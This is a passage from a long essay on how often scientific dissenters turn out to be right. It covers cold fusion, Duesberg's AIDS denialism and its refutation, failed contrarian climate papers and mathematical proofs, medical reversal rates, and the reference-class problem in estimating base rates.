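Google later paid for a much more thorough check, which involved about 30 scientists at its peak. They reported in *Revisiting the cold case of cold fusion* (2019) that they had found no evidence of the effect. One of them, the Canadian chemist Curtis Berlinguette, went on to build a device that fires deuterium into palladium and causes a small amount of fusion by known means. Berlinguette explains in *The Thunderbird Reactor* that loading the other side of the palladium with deuterium from an electrochemical cell raised the fusion rate by 15%. The device does not generate energy. Feldman's *Nuclear fusion persists at ultralow energies inside metal foils* (August 2026) reported another experiment suggesting that a metal's interior affects how deuterium fuses.

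Some philosophers think that scientists treated cold fusion unfairly. Messinger, Metzler and Price point out in *Gatekeeping* (2026) that physicists came to regard it as disreputable as well as false, and that it has recently received government funding again in the United States and Europe. Quanta Magazine's *Is There Anything Left in the Dream of Cold Fusion?* (2026) reports that Huw Price also thinks scientists are too quick to reject the complaint that they were dismissive, and that a journal had just turned down his paper about it.

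Price and his colleagues have a point about testing. In *Has the case for fusion gone cold?*, Ball considers Berlinguette's team right that hydrogen inside palladium was worth studying, whether or not Fleischmann and Pons were right. But Fleischmann and Pons's central claim was that fusion produced the heat in their jar, and more than 35 years later there is still no good evidence for it.

### Peter Duesberg and AIDS

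In 1970, Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, helped identify the first known cancer gene in a virus. In 1987, when nearly all AIDS researchers accepted that HIV caused the disease, he argued in the journal *Cancer Research* that it did not. He came to believe that HIV was harmless and that AIDS in America and Europe resulted from recreational drugs and later from AZT, the first drug against the virus.

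Duesberg's objections were plausible in 1987. Researchers could find HIV in only a small fraction of the immune cells it was supposed to be destroying, and people fell ill years after infection, whereas most viruses cause illness within weeks. He also argued that nobody had satisfied Koch's postulates, the criteria Marshall had tried to meet by infecting himself. In 1995 two research groups largely answered the first two objections by showing that the virus multiplies rapidly throughout the years when patients seem well.

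Duesberg's theory predicted that drug users would develop AIDS whether or not they had HIV. In 1993 Martin Schechter and his colleagues in Vancouver reported on 715 gay men they had followed for a median of more than eight years. All 136 cases of AIDS occurred among the 365 men who had HIV, although many of the others had used the drugs that Duesberg blamed.

British haemophiliacs provided an even better test, because those with HIV had caught it from contaminated blood products, not through drug use. Sarah Darby and her colleagues reported in 1995 that about 8 in 1,000 severe haemophiliacs without HIV died each year, while the rate among those with HIV had reached 81 in 1,000 by the early 1990s. In 1996 doctors began combining several anti-HIV drugs, and AIDS deaths fell sharply wherever patients could get them, which is very hard to explain if such drugs cause AIDS.

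From the start, most researchers rejected Duesberg's claim that HIV does not cause AIDS, and direct tests refuted it within about eight years. He never accepted that he was wrong. In 2000, South African President Thabo Mbeki appointed him and several others who shared his doubts to an advisory panel on AIDS. Mbeki's government delayed the use of anti-HIV drugs, including one that helps prevent mothers from infecting their babies, until court orders and public pressure forced it to change its policy.

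Pride Chigwedere and his colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delays caused more than 330,000 deaths between 2000 and 2005, and that 35,000 babies were born with HIV as a result. They compared the number of people who received the drugs with the number South Africa could feasibly have treated. The total is uncertain because it depends on how fast treatment could have expanded. Mbeki and his ministers also bear more of the responsibility than Duesberg does. No other failed dissent described here did comparable harm. Publishing Duesberg's objections and checking them against patient records did little harm. The deaths happened because a government acted on his claim after researchers had tested it and found it false.

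### Papers against human-caused warming

Famous cases like these cannot show how often dissenters fail, because people remember them for being unusual. In a more systematic study, *Learning from mistakes in climate research* (2015), Rasmus Benestad of the Norwegian Meteorological Institute and six colleagues re-examined 38 papers that contradict the consensus on human-caused warming. They found flaws in all 38, many of them serious, according to Quartz's *There is still scientific research that says man-made climate change is a myth*. They also published their code so that anyone could check their work.

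The most common flaw was leaving out data that did not fit. Nuccitelli, in *Here's what happens when you try to replicate climate contrarian papers*, gives the example of a 2011 paper that explained past temperatures by cycles of the Moon and Sun. Its model matched the 4,000 years of data that its authors kept, but not the roughly 6,000 earlier years they discarded. They still used the model to forecast the future climate.

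Nuccitelli, a co-author, also describes curve fitting, which means stretching and combining regular cycles until they resemble the temperature record. Enough adjustable cycles will fit almost any record, whether or not they have any physical effect. Some authors did this with the orbits of Jupiter and Saturn. Others left out well-established physics or treated related measurements as independent. Benestad adds that most of the authors had not worked in climate research for long.

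In *Let's learn from mistakes* (2015), a blog post about the project, Benestad says the team deliberately chose the most visible contrarian papers to find out why they disagreed with the rest. He accepts that the result is not a statistical study. Even if the sample had been random, finding no sound papers among 38 would be consistent with up to about 8% of such papers being sound. Several of the papers also shared authors, so they were not 38 separate attempts.

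A more serious weakness is that the team did not examine a matched sample of mainstream papers. Benestad thought such a sample would not have answered his question and that errors would be harder to find in it. Nuccitelli concedes that the same scrutiny would undoubtedly uncover some errors in mainstream papers. He says such flaws were the norm among the contrarian papers, but without a comparison nobody can tell how much more common they were there. A reader of Benestad's post suggested that the team could make a comparison with little effort by checking the least-cited paper by each of five leading climate scientists.

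Nuccitelli noted in *Agnotology, Climastrology, and Replicability Examined in a New Study* (2013) that Ross McKitrick, Craig Loehle and Jan-Erik Solheim, who were among the criticised authors, had commented on an earlier draft during an open review. McKitrick, an economist, later wrote in a comment on Benestad's post that the versions he reviewed had contained egregious errors. Richard Tol, another economist who had reviewed the paper, objected that 38 papers were too many to replicate properly and too few to reveal a pattern. He also thought many of the criticisms missed the papers' main findings.

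Tol's last objection matters most, because a flawed paper can still have a true conclusion. Anyone who had checked Wegener's work in the same way in 1926 would have found a serious error in his measurements of Greenland, but he was right that the continents move. Benestad's team showed that these 38 papers are poor evidence against the consensus. The main reason to think their conclusions are also wrong is the strength of the evidence for human-caused warming. Another good reason, from Nuccitelli, is that the papers contradict one another. Some attribute warming mainly to the Sun, others to the planets or the oceans. These cannot all be the main cause, so many of the papers would have to be wrong even if the consensus were wrong too.

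### Wrong proofs in mathematics

Mathematicians have kept better records of failure, partly because of a prize. Around 1637, Pierre de Fermat wrote that no three positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ for any whole number *n* greater than 2, and that he had a proof too long for the margin of his book. Nobody found such a proof among his papers. Paul Wolfskehl, a German industrialist, left 100,000 marks to the first person to prove the theorem, and the academy of sciences in Göttingen announced the prize in 1908.

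The Göttingen academy registered 621 attempts to prove Fermat's Last Theorem in the first year of the Wolfskehl Prize. Edmund Landau, a mathematician at Göttingen, gave the manuscripts to his students to check and had cards printed that thanked the sender and left blanks for the page and line of the first mistake. Three or four attempts a month were still arriving in the 1970s, when the correspondence filled about three metres of shelf. Andrew Wiles collected the prize in 1997. Nobody counted all the attempts, but one success against the first year's total alone is fewer than 1 in 600, so the true share must be lower.

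Gerhard Woeginger, an Austrian computer scientist, kept a similar record for the P versus NP question on his website. He listed 116 claimed solutions dating from 1986 to 2016, none of which experts have accepted. Sixty-one claimed that P equals NP, 49 claimed that it does not, and the other six reached other conclusions, such as that nobody can ever settle the question.

More than half of the claimed proofs on Woeginger's list conclude that P equals NP, a view that only a small minority of theorists favour, possibly because this looks easier to prove. The author only has to describe a fast method for one suitably hard problem, and it isn't difficult to invent a method that works on every example the author happens to try. To prove the opposite, someone has to rule out every possible fast method, including those nobody has thought of.

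Some of the people on the list were professional researchers. In August 2010 Vinay Deolalikar, a researcher at Hewlett-Packard, circulated a long proof that P does not equal NP. Several eminent mathematicians and computer scientists dropped other work to check it, and within about a week they had found gaps that nobody has repaired.

These are records of failed proofs, which are related to dissent but distinct from it. The Wolfskehl Prize paid nothing for disproving Fermat's Last Theorem, so everyone who competed for it was trying to prove what most mathematicians believed. They disagreed with the experts only about whether their proofs worked. Even the 61 people who claimed that P equals NP contradicted a majority leaning, not a consensus. The two records therefore indicate how often people are right when they think they have solved a problem that defeated the experts, but not how often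 experts are wrong about what is true.

A mistake in a proof can sometimes be fixed. Andrew Wiles announced a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 1993, then found a serious gap while answering a referee's questions. He needed another year and the help of his former student Richard Taylor to close it.

### Scientists who were right and later wrong

The biologist Lynn Margulis and the astronomer Fred Hoyle were each right about something important and also made several other bold claims. Their records help test whether someone who has been right against the experts once is more likely to be right again.

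| Scientist | Claim | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Margulis | Mitochondria and chloroplasts descend from bacteria | Accepted |
| Margulis | The whip-like tails of many cells also descend from bacteria | Not accepted |
| Margulis | HIV may not cause AIDS | Rejected |
| Hoyle | Carbon has an energy level that lets stars produce it | Confirmed |
| Hoyle | The universe had no beginning | Rejected |
| Hoyle | Influenza viruses arrive from space | Rejected |
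| Hoyle | A famous fossil bird is a forgery | Rejected |

Margulis argued in 1967 that mitochondria, which release energy in cells, and chloroplasts, which capture sunlight in plants, both began as bacteria living inside other cells. A few biologists had proposed this decades earlier and persuaded hardly anyone, and by her account about fifteen journals rejected her paper. By the early 1980s genetic comparisons had shown that she was right. She also claimed in that paper that the tails some cells use to swim came from bacteria, but similar comparisons have never supported this.

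In 2009 Lynn Margulis used her membership in the US National Academy of Sciences to help Donald Williamson, a retired zoologist, publish a paper in the academy's journal. Williamson argued that caterpillars exist because the ancestors of butterflies interbred with velvet worms, a distantly related group of soft-bodied animals. Within months, Michael Hart and Richard Grosberg replied in the same journal that the known genomes ruled this out.

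Fred Hoyle's great success was predicting in 1953 that the carbon nucleus had a particular energy level, which physicists had not established, because stars could not otherwise make enough carbon. William Fowler and his colleagues at the California Institute of Technology were doubtful, but the experimenters looked for the level and found it. In 1948 Hoyle had also proposed the steady-state theory, with Hermann Bondi and Thomas Gold. It holds that the universe has always existed and that new matter forms as it expands. The theory was respectable at the time, since astronomers had not settled the question. In 1965 radio astronomers reported faint radiation from every direction in the sky, which the rival Big Bang theory had predicted. Nearly everyone else gave up the steady-state theory, but Hoyle defended versions of it until his death in 2001.

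His claim about the fossil was further from his own subject. In the 1980s he and several colleagues said that someone had faked the feathers on the Natural History Museum's *Archaeopteryx* by pressing them into a layer of cement. The museum's scientists showed in 1986 that hairline cracks ran through the feathered areas and matched on the two halves of the slab, which a forger could not have arranged.

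Margulis and Hoyle may have had both successes and failures simply because they kept making bold claims. People who do so will have more of both than their cautious colleagues, and admirers then judge their next claim by the famous success. Dissenters do tend to be more reliable in their own fields than outside them, but Margulis was both right and wrong about cell biology in the same paper, and Hoyle's biggest mistake was in astronomy, his own field.

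Two scientists chosen because their cases are striking cannot show how often dissenters who were right once are right again. An earlier success probably makes a new dissent somewhat more credible, since it shows that the person can find evidence others missed. But even a scientist with the extraordinary record of being right in a quarter of their dissents would probably be wrong in the next one.

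### Why failures leave fewer traces

Even the best records omit many failures. The Göttingen academy immediately returned proofs that were complete nonsense, so the worst attempts are the least likely to survive in its files. Woeginger could list only public claims that somebody had told him about. Neither record includes people who found their own mistake and told no one.

Scientists have little reason to write up their failures. Wood wrote in his letter that many physicists had spent "days and weeks" trying in vain to see N-rays, and most of them probably never published anything about it. Once Rousseau had explained polywater, its supporters went back to their other research. By contrast, a dissenter who turns out to be right may give a Nobel lecture, write a memoir and appear in textbooks.

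It can also be hard to publish a study of failures. Five journals rejected Benestad's paper before a sixth accepted it. One reviewer called it a summary of supposed errors in an arbitrary set of papers and suggested a blog instead. Matthew Huber, the editor who turned it down after the open review, wrote that many of the papers it examined made the same logical mistake of thinking that finding something else that correlates with temperature disproves the effect of carbon dioxide. He asked whether anyone needed 70 pages to see this. His decision was reasonable for a journal that wants new science, but if every editor reasons that way, no journal will publish studies of how often dissenters are wrong.

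The failures people remember are also unrepresentative. Blondlot, Deryagin, Fleischmann and Duesberg were all accomplished scientists who published in serious journals, and each of their stories has a memorable detail, such as a missing prism or a sweaty T-shirt. Far more wrong dissents probably came from people with weaker evidence whom nobody bothered to refute.

Dissenters can seem to be right far more often than they are if historians remember the successes better than the failures. Suppose again that 10 of 1,000 dissents are right. If historians remember nine of those 10 but only 5% of the 990 wrong ones, they will know of nine successes and about 50 failures. Dissenters will then seem to be right about 15% of the time, when the true figure is 1%.

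## How often consensus fails and what that implies for dissenters

Nobody appears to have surveyed all the dissenting claims in science, or even in one large field, and counted how many were right. In 2001 the philosopher Peter Lewis wrote that judging science by its history would require "a thorough survey of past theories, true and false, successful and unsuccessful", and that nobody had attempted one. Magnus and Callender quote him in *Realist Ennui and the Base Rate Fallacy* (2004) and doubt that there is a neutral way to count theories. Newtonian mechanics changed over time and differed from one physicist to another, so it could count as one theory or as dozens.

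Without such a survey, nobody can say how often dissenters in general are right. But we can put an upper limit on the rate, because a dissenter can be right only if the consensus is wrong.

### A ceiling on the success of dissenters

Let *q* be the probability that a consensus is wrong. Suppose that dissenters have proposed *k* rival claims, and that these are incompatible, so at most one of them can be true. The chance that one of the rivals is true is then the sum of their separate chances. That sum cannot exceed *q*, because every rival requires the consensus to be false. So:

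average probability of a rival ≤ *q* / *k*

If *q* is 5% and there are ten rivals, the average rival has at most a 0.5% chance of being true. Suppose 50 of 1,000 consensus claims are wrong. With ten rivals to each consensus claim, there are 10,000 dissenting claims, of which at most 50 can be right. The number may be lower, because sometimes nobody has proposed the true answer.

This is only an average. One rival might have nearly all of the 5% and the other nine almost none, and the formula doesn't show which rival that is.

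A dissenter who claims only that the consensus is false has the full probability *q* of being right, here 5%, which is ten times the average for a specific rival. Peter Duesberg made both kinds of claim when he denied that HIV causes AIDS and blamed drugs instead. The drug claim could be true only if the denial was true and he had also picked the right alternative. Dissenters often treat evidence against the consensus as support for their own theory, but it may support other theories just as much, as with the conflicting explanations of warming in the contrarian climate papers.

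Dividing by *k* works only if the rival claims exclude one another. An infection and a painkiller can both cause ulcers, so someone who blamed infection in 1980 and someone who blamed painkillers could both have been right. Also, *k* is the number of rival claims, not the number of dissenters. If ten dissenters all support the same rival claim, *k* is 1 and each of them has up to a 5% chance of being right.

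Dissenters may also tend to attack consensuses with weak evidence behind them, which would make the relevant *q* higher than the average for science. It is not obvious that they do, since vaccines and climate change attract many dissenters and the evidence on both is very strong.

It is usually possible to count the rivals, at least roughly, but much harder to estimate *q*. The published figures that bear on it range from almost zero to 86%.

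### The pessimistic induction

The highest figure comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan. In 1981 he listed a dozen once-successful theories that scientists now reject. They included phlogiston, a substance that burning materials supposedly released, and caloric, a fluid that supposedly carried heat. He wrote that for every successful past theory whose basic entities scientists still believe in, one could find half a dozen whose entities they now reject. That would make the failure rate six in seven, or about 86%. Philosophers use the term "pessimistic induction" for the argument that because past theories failed, present ones probably will too.

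Laudan's ratio was an estimate, introduced with "I daresay", rather than a count. Mizrahi, in *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, objects that Laudan chose his examples to make a point, and cites the philosopher Ludwig Fahrbach on how old they are. Scientists abandoned every theory on the list more than a century ago, when only about 5% of all scientific work had been done. The failure of theories like phlogiston is therefore weak evidence that theories tested by thousands of people with modern instruments will also fail.

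Ruhmkorff, in *Global and Local Pessimistic Meta-Inductions*, objects that theories about the same subject do not fail independently, so eliminating false ones can make the surviving one more likely to be true. Similarly, a detective who clears five suspects should suspect the remaining people more, rather than conclude that nobody committed the murder.

This works only if the true theory is among the candidates. Ruhmkorff illustrates the problem with an urn of 100 balls, in which a single red ball represents the true theory. There is a 10% chance that the red ball fell out before anyone started drawing. The last column follows from his figures.

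| White balls drawn so far | Chance that the red ball is missing | Chance that the next ball is red |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 18% | 1.6% |
| 90 | 53% | 4.7% |
| 99 | 92% | 8.3% |

Each failure raises both the chance that the next theory is true and the chance that nobody has thought of the true theory yet. How quickly they rise depends on the number of balls and on the 10%, and nobody knows the equivalent figures for a real science. So even a long, accurate list of failed theories doesn't determine *q*.

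### A random sample

Mizrahi tried to replace Laudan's examples with a random sample of posits, meaning things that a theory says exist. He searched Oxford's dictionaries of chemistry and physics and its companion to the history of science for the words "theory", "entity" and "posit". This produced 1,046 entries, and he drew 40 at random. He judged that scientists still accept 32, including electrons, enzymes and isotopes, have abandoned three (the ether, absolute space and epigenesis), and are still debating five.

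Three out of 40 is 7.5%, far below Laudan's 86%. The sample is so small that, from chance alone, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

Some of the sorting is doubtful. Mizrahi put jumping genes, stretches of DNA that move around the genome, among the debated posits, but geneticists have accepted them for decades, and Barbara McClintock won a Nobel Prize in 1983 for discovering them. Epigenesis, the idea that an embryo's organs form gradually instead of growing from a preexisting miniature, is an odd choice for the abandoned group because biologists broadly accept it. The other four debated posits, such as superstrings and the multiverse, never had a consensus behind them, so they should not count for or against consensus.

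A bigger problem is that dictionaries favour ideas that have survived. A dictionary of chemistry mainly covers words that chemists still use. Mizrahi notes that the dictionaries do have entries on discarded theories, including caloric and phlogiston, but these are famous. A mistaken belief that everyone held for 20 years and then forgot is unlikely to have an entry. Many of the accepted items, such as oxidation and electric potential, are also things hardly any dissenter would dispute, and including them lowers the failure rate.

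Words can also stay in use after the beliefs attached to them are abandoned. Mizrahi considers the example of "planet", which meant a wandering star to ancient astronomers and a body that circles the Sun to Copernicus. He replies that a word can keep referring to the same things while beliefs about them change. That may be right, but dissenters dispute beliefs. In a sample of words, "planet" would count as a success for the consensus, although Copernicus overturned much of what astronomers believed about planets.

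His additional searches are weaker evidence. He took 50 search results from life-science articles published since 1982, found 32 current posits in them, and noted that this is more than the 12 items on Laudan's list. But recent articles naturally discuss things that scientists currently believe in, and Laudan chose how many items to list. In a similar search in physics, he counted the multiverse as a current posit, though his main sample lists it as debated.

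So Mizrahi's study gives good reason to reject an 86% failure rate for scientific ideas in general. The 7.5% figure is rough and probably too low.

### Claims that almost every scientist accepts

Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science*, maintains that nobody has ever overturned a scientific claim that 95% of the relevant scientists called a fact, provided their community was large, international and diverse. His view implies a *q* close to zero for such claims.

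A record with no failures is stronger evidence when it covers more claims. If 100 independent claims had passed the test and none had failed, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. With 1,000 claims, the limit would be about 0.3%. Nobody polled scientists about most historical claims at the time, so historians have to judge long afterwards which would have reached 95% agreement.

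Vickers argues that the permanence of the continents is not a counterexample because it met neither condition, and the disagreement between American and European geologists supports him. But the claim that continents do not move sideways may be a better test. Eduard Suess rejected permanence but, according to *Historic Dispute*, also ruled out sideways movement, and the Americans agreed with him about that. Before 1912, nearly all geologists on both sides would probably have accepted this claim, and they were wrong. The best defence is that most of them had never examined the question, so they held it as a working assumption and did not consider it established. That is reasonable, but it means the result depends heavily on which claim a historian chooses to test.

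The diversity condition is harder to defend. Nineteenth-century physicists were very sure of some ideas that relativity and quantum theory later replaced. Vickers answers that about 99% of them were men, so the community was not diverse enough, and he admits that this may look like an easy way out. Reviewers of his book have objected that he never says how much diversity is enough, or why a community of men must lack diverse perspectives. Taken literally, the condition would exclude almost every consensus from before the twentieth century. It also lets a defender dismiss any failed consensus by saying that the community was too uniform for the failure to count.

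Vickers can reply that any claim that passes his test is safe, though some safe claims may fail it. That lets him make the test as strict as he likes, but a stricter test covers fewer claims. In his own survey, even agreement that a virus causes COVID-19 fell just short of 95%.

In *Don't we all believe in scientific facts*, a reply to critics, Vickers observes that three of his reviewers all seem to accept that some scientific claims are established facts. This is the most useful part of his case. Someone who denies that South America and Africa were once joined has practically no chance of being right, however often dissenters are right about other questions. But not every claim that a journalist or a committee describes as the consensus deserves the same confidence.

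### Medical practices that failed when tested

Failure rates are easier to measure in medicine because researchers can test an accepted treatment in a randomised trial. Prasad, Vandross and colleagues (2013), in *A decade of reversal*, reviewed original articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010. They counted a practice as reversed when a study found it no better than a lesser one, such as an older treatment or none. HospiMedica's *Reversal of established medical practice common* reports that of 363 articles that tested an established practice, 146 (40.2%) reversed it. Another 38% reaffirmed the practice, and the rest were inconclusive.

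Advisory Board's *Mayo Clinic 146 common practices we should reconsider* (2013) opened by claiming that about 40% of current medical practices may be ineffective. That does not follow from the practices researchers have tested, because those are not typical. Doctors can ethically run a randomised trial only when there is real doubt about which treatment is better, so they can't test insulin by withholding it from half of a group of children with type 1 diabetes. Editors at leading journals also favour results that would change what doctors do, and a reversal is more likely to do that than a confirmation.

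Some untested practices would also fail if tested. According to *The reversal of cardiology practices*, most heart treatments have never been through a randomised trial, and only 11% of the main American heart guidelines rest on the highest grade of evidence. The failure rate for medicine as a whole is therefore unknown, but it is probably below 40%, because the practices that everyone has good reason to trust are the least likely to be tested.

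A larger study by some of the same researchers found a lower rate. In *A comprehensive review of randomized clinical trials in three medical journals*, Herrera-Perez, Haslam and colleagues (2019) examined 3,017 trials and identified 396 reversals, which they report as 13% of all the trials. But 1,373 of these tested new treatments, which cannot be reversed. Among the 1,644 trials of established practices, the share is 24%. For cancer treatments alone, *The frequency of medical reversals in a cross-sectional analysis* reports 64 reversals among 495 trials of established practices, or about 13%.

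These counts include some practices that few people would call a consensus. Herrera-Perez and colleagues treated a practice as established if a guideline recommended it or if they could show that people used it outside trials. One of their reversals concerns wearable activity trackers for weight loss, and another concerns yearly mammograms for women in their forties. In the mammogram trial, deaths from breast cancer were 17% lower in the group offered screening, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial neither proved nor ruled out a benefit. Systematic reviews confirmed 209 of the 396 reversals. If only those are counted, the reversal rate among trials of established practices falls from 24% to 13%.

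A failed practice is also different from a failed theory. Doctors gave stroke patients tight thigh-length stockings to prevent blood clots in their legs. In a trial of about 2,500 patients, clots formed in 10% of those who wore the stockings and 10.5% of those who did not. Doctors had reason to stop using the stockings, but nobody had to change their mind about how clots form. Doctors often adopt treatments before the evidence is good because patients need help now, so wide use does not show that researchers considered the question closed.

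Someone who had doubted that the stockings worked would have been right, but a reversal seldom shows that a rival theory is true. These rates therefore correspond to *q*, not to the much lower chance that a specific alternative is true.

Individual findings are even less reliable. Ruhmkorff discusses a study by John Ioannidis of medical papers with more than 1,000 citations. Among those that later researchers had tested with stronger studies, 41% were contradicted or had reported an effect at least twice as large as the stronger studies found. For example, a 1993 study suggested that vitamin E reduces heart disease, but a more powerful one in 2000 found no effect. But a famous paper is not a consensus. Ruhmkorff thinks such results justify caution about the first studies of a medical question, but don't add up to a case against science in general. They give no reason, for example, to doubt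 that germs cause disease.

### How often papers disagree

Another approach is to measure how often scientists contradict each other in print. Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Disagreement in the Scientific Literature*, searched more than four million papers for sentences that cite other work and contain terms such as "no consensus" or "controversy". Two people checked a sample of the results for each search, and the team kept the 23 searches in which at least 80% of the sampled sentences expressed disagreement.

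The team found disagreement in 0.31% of the citing sentences. The rate was 0.61% in the social sciences and humanities, 0.41% in biomedicine, 0.29% in the life and earth sciences, 0.15% in the physical sciences and engineering, and 0.06% in mathematics and computing. These figures understate the absolute rates because the team preferred missing cases to including false ones, though a few false cases still got in, such as a paper about using debates in the classroom. Two earlier studies, which used other methods and definitions, found 0.8% and 2.4%.

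None of these percentages is an error rate, because the author who disagrees may be the one who is wrong. Scientists also rarely cite anyone for a textbook fact, so most of the disputes are about recent findings, which no consensus covers yet. A low rate of disagreement could mean that a field has got things right or that its members are too ready to agree.

Researchers who study the distant past, such as palaeontologists, disagree more than most other life and earth scientists. Lamers and colleagues suggest this is because these researchers cannot easily run experiments and must argue from incomplete records. If so, a supposed consensus about the distant past deserves a closer look than one in chemistry, but the figures do not show how much more often it fails.

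### Whether the base rate can be known

Magnus and Callender argue that the search for a general failure rate is hopeless. Philosophers have long disputed whether successful theories are probably true. Some say they are, because otherwise their success would be a miracle, and others reply with the pessimistic induction. Magnus and Callender say both sides ignore the base rate. If true theories are rare enough to begin with, most successful theories could be false even if success is excellent evidence of truth.

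They then argue that if there is some independent way to find out what share of current theories are true, nobody needs the argument from success. Without one, anyone who picks a figure for that share is assuming the answer.

Two replies defend the argument from success against the charge that it commits the base rate fallacy. *The ‘No Miracles Argument’ Does Not Commit The Base Rate Fallacy* (2019) points out that the argument is only about well-established theories, a much smaller group. Henderson (2017), in *The no miracles argument and the base rate fallacy*, objects that the criticism treats theories as if they were drawn at random. Both points seem fair, but neither provides a base rate, and restricting the group helps only if we know the rate within it. The dissents that reach the public are not a random sample either, because journalists and publishers select them for being surprising.

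The dilemma does count against Mizrahi's 7.5%. He classed a posit as accepted if scientists accept it today, so his figure shows how often they have changed their minds so far. Using it as the chance that a current belief is false means assuming they will keep changing their minds at a similar rate.

This objection is less damaging to the medical figures. A randomised trial can show that a treatment fails however many doctors believe in it, so it provides the independent check that Magnus and Callender ask for. They accept that such checks exist for particular questions. Physicists looking for the W boson, a particle that theory had predicted, needed to know how often other events would look like it, and they could work this out from theories they had tested separately. Vindication is also easier to count than truth, because historians can record whether scientists later accepted a claim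 on new evidence without first proving that today's science is correct.

The objection rules out a single failure rate for all of science, but researchers can still calculate rates for narrower groups of claims, as long as somebody has tested those claims.

### The choice of reference class

Using a narrower group again raises the problem of which group to choose. Suppose a doctor heard Barry Marshall speak in 1983 and wanted a base rate for his claim. The rate was perhaps 13% to 40% for challenges to established treatments, judging by later counts of reversals. It was zero for earlier claims that a particular microbe causes ulcers, since Turck's and Rosenow's had both failed. It was probably much higher for claims by researchers who had grown a new organism from their patients, but there were few cases to estimate it from.

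All three descriptions of Marshall's claim were accurate. This is the reference-class problem, and it has no general solution. The editor who judged Gallo's retrovirus paper also faced it. The most similar claims may be too few to be informative. If one of four similar claims was right, the observed rate is 25%, but the true rate could be anything from under 1% to about 80%.

People can also bias the estimate, often without meaning to, by choosing a reference class that suits their view of the dissenter. Admirers compare him with Wegener, while critics compare him with people who claim to have built perpetual-motion machines. Choosing the class before looking up its success rate helps, as does defining it by things that affect whether a claim is true, such as the quality of the tests, rather than by how lonely or persecuted the dissenter is.

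Someone estimating a dissenting claim's chances can also count the same evidence twice. If they compare the claim only with past dissents that had good laboratory tests, their starting estimate already reflects the quality of the tests. Raising the odds further because the claim's tests are good would exaggerate its chances.

The most practical safeguard is to try several classes and see whether the decision changes. The table below does this for the classes in this section, treating each past failure rate as the chance that a similar accepted view is wrong now. The third column divides that chance among ten incompatible rivals, a number assumed in every row. The results are upper limits.

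With ten rivals, the average specific dissent has less than a 9% chance of being right in every row, so the choice of class doesn't affect whether anyone should believe it, but it can affect whether the claim is worth testing. The $1 million test in the earlier example, for a discovery worth $50 million, pays for itself only if the claim has more than a 2% chance of being right, and the chance is above 2% in some rows and below it in others.

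| Reference class | Chance that the accepted view is wrong (*q*) | Average chance for each of ten rivals, at most | Where *q* comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful theories of the past | 86% | 8.6% | Assumed: Laudan's impression |
| Established medical practices tested in one journal, 2001–2010 | 40% | 4.0% | Measured: 146 of 363 |
| Established medical practices tested in three journals, 2003–2017 | 24% | 2.4% | Measured: 396 of 1,644 |
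| Established cancer practices tested in trials, 2009–2018 | 13% | 1.3% | Measured: 64 of 495 |
| Theoretical posits in reference works | 7.5% | 0.75% | Measured: 3 of 40, with doubtful sorting |
| The consensus in the worked example | 5% | 0.5% | Assumed |
| Claims that at least 95% of a large, diverse community call facts | Near zero | Near zero | Assumed: a historical judgement, not a count |

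## What distinguished the dissenters who were right

A reference class gives every claim in it the same chance of being right. To tell dissents apart, people need markers, which are early signs that a claim is more likely to be right. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, describes himself in *You May Be a Contrarian, but That Doesn't Necessarily Make You Correct* as especially eager to find ways that conventional wisdom could be wrong. But he argues in *Contrarian Excuses* that contrarian views are less accurate on average, so a contrarian who wants outsiders to believe him should point to "strong outside indicators" that go with being right.

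Hanson complains that most contrarians offer excuses instead. They say that people laughed at Galileo too, that the experts are biased, that they have written in far more detail than their critics, or that few people who have studied their theory closely reject it. These are poor signs that a dissenter is right, because nearly every dissenter can say the same. A theory's supporters usually write more about it than its critics do, and people who find it absurd seldom spend years studying it.

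Other writers have proposed markers that might better identify the dissenters who are right. These concern the dissenter, the evidence, the experts' supposed mistake, or how the dissenter responds to tests.

### The dissenter

Relevant training should help, because a trained person knows what the accepted theory explains and which mistakes others have already made. Science 2.0's *How to be an Iconoclast in Biology* summarises the work of historians Oren Harman and Michael Dietrich on rebels in the life sciences. Many of them brought ideas from another discipline, but they began with a serious understanding of the consensus they attacked.

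Scott Alexander noticed something similar in *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus*. The contrarians he respects often know a field well but learned it from outside, such as Irving Kirsch, a psychologist who studies antidepressants. Alexander admits that this description also fits Graham Hancock, a journalist who combined archaeological oddities into a theory of lost civilisations that Alexander calls "completely bonkers". The historians and Alexander both started with people who had attracted attention, so neither can show how many outsiders with the same background were wrong.

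The best-known attempt to score dissenters, *The Crackpot Index* (1998) by the mathematical physicist John Baez, is partly a joke. Everyone starts with −5 points. A theorist gains 10 points for offering prize money to anyone who finds a flaw, 40 for comparing himself to Galileo, and 50 for claiming a revolutionary theory that makes no concrete testable predictions. According to a note with a reprint titled *A simple method for rating potentially revolutionary contributions to physics*, Baez learned the signs while moderating an online physics forum.

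The index is probably good at recognising the sort of people who wrote to that forum, but it is much less useful for professional scientists. Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons made a testable claim about cold fusion and would have scored very low. *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, which the mathematician Chris Caldwell adapted for an email list about prime numbers, subtracts five points for each refereed publication in a closely related area. Under a similar rule for virology, Peter Duesberg would have started far below zero when he denied that HIV causes AIDS.

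A good track record is only weak evidence that a dissenter is right, as the mixed careers of Lynn Margulis and Fred Hoyle suggest. One reason may be temperament. In *The Correct Contrarian Cluster*, the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests that someone who holds one contrarian view is more likely than average to hold others, though he says he could not cite an experiment that proves it. If he is right, a habitual dissenter's latest dissent is less informative than a first dissent from someone who usually agrees with colleagues.

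People may also dissent because the accepted rules don't suit them. In *Best Case Contrarians*, Hanson imagines a salmon that urges the others to mate at the river's mouth and skip the dangerous swim upstream. The others should wonder whether weak swimmers are more likely to make that argument. Similarly, a scientist who cannot get papers published has a motive to attack peer review, although the attack may still be justified.

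Ridicule hardly distinguishes right dissenters from wrong ones, because nearly all dissenters face rejection. Alexander suggests that the kind of rejection matters. In his experience, crackpots meet fierce opposition, while better contrarians meet something closer to boredom. He knows this rule is unreliable, since astronomers also ignore Time Cube, a notoriously incoherent website.

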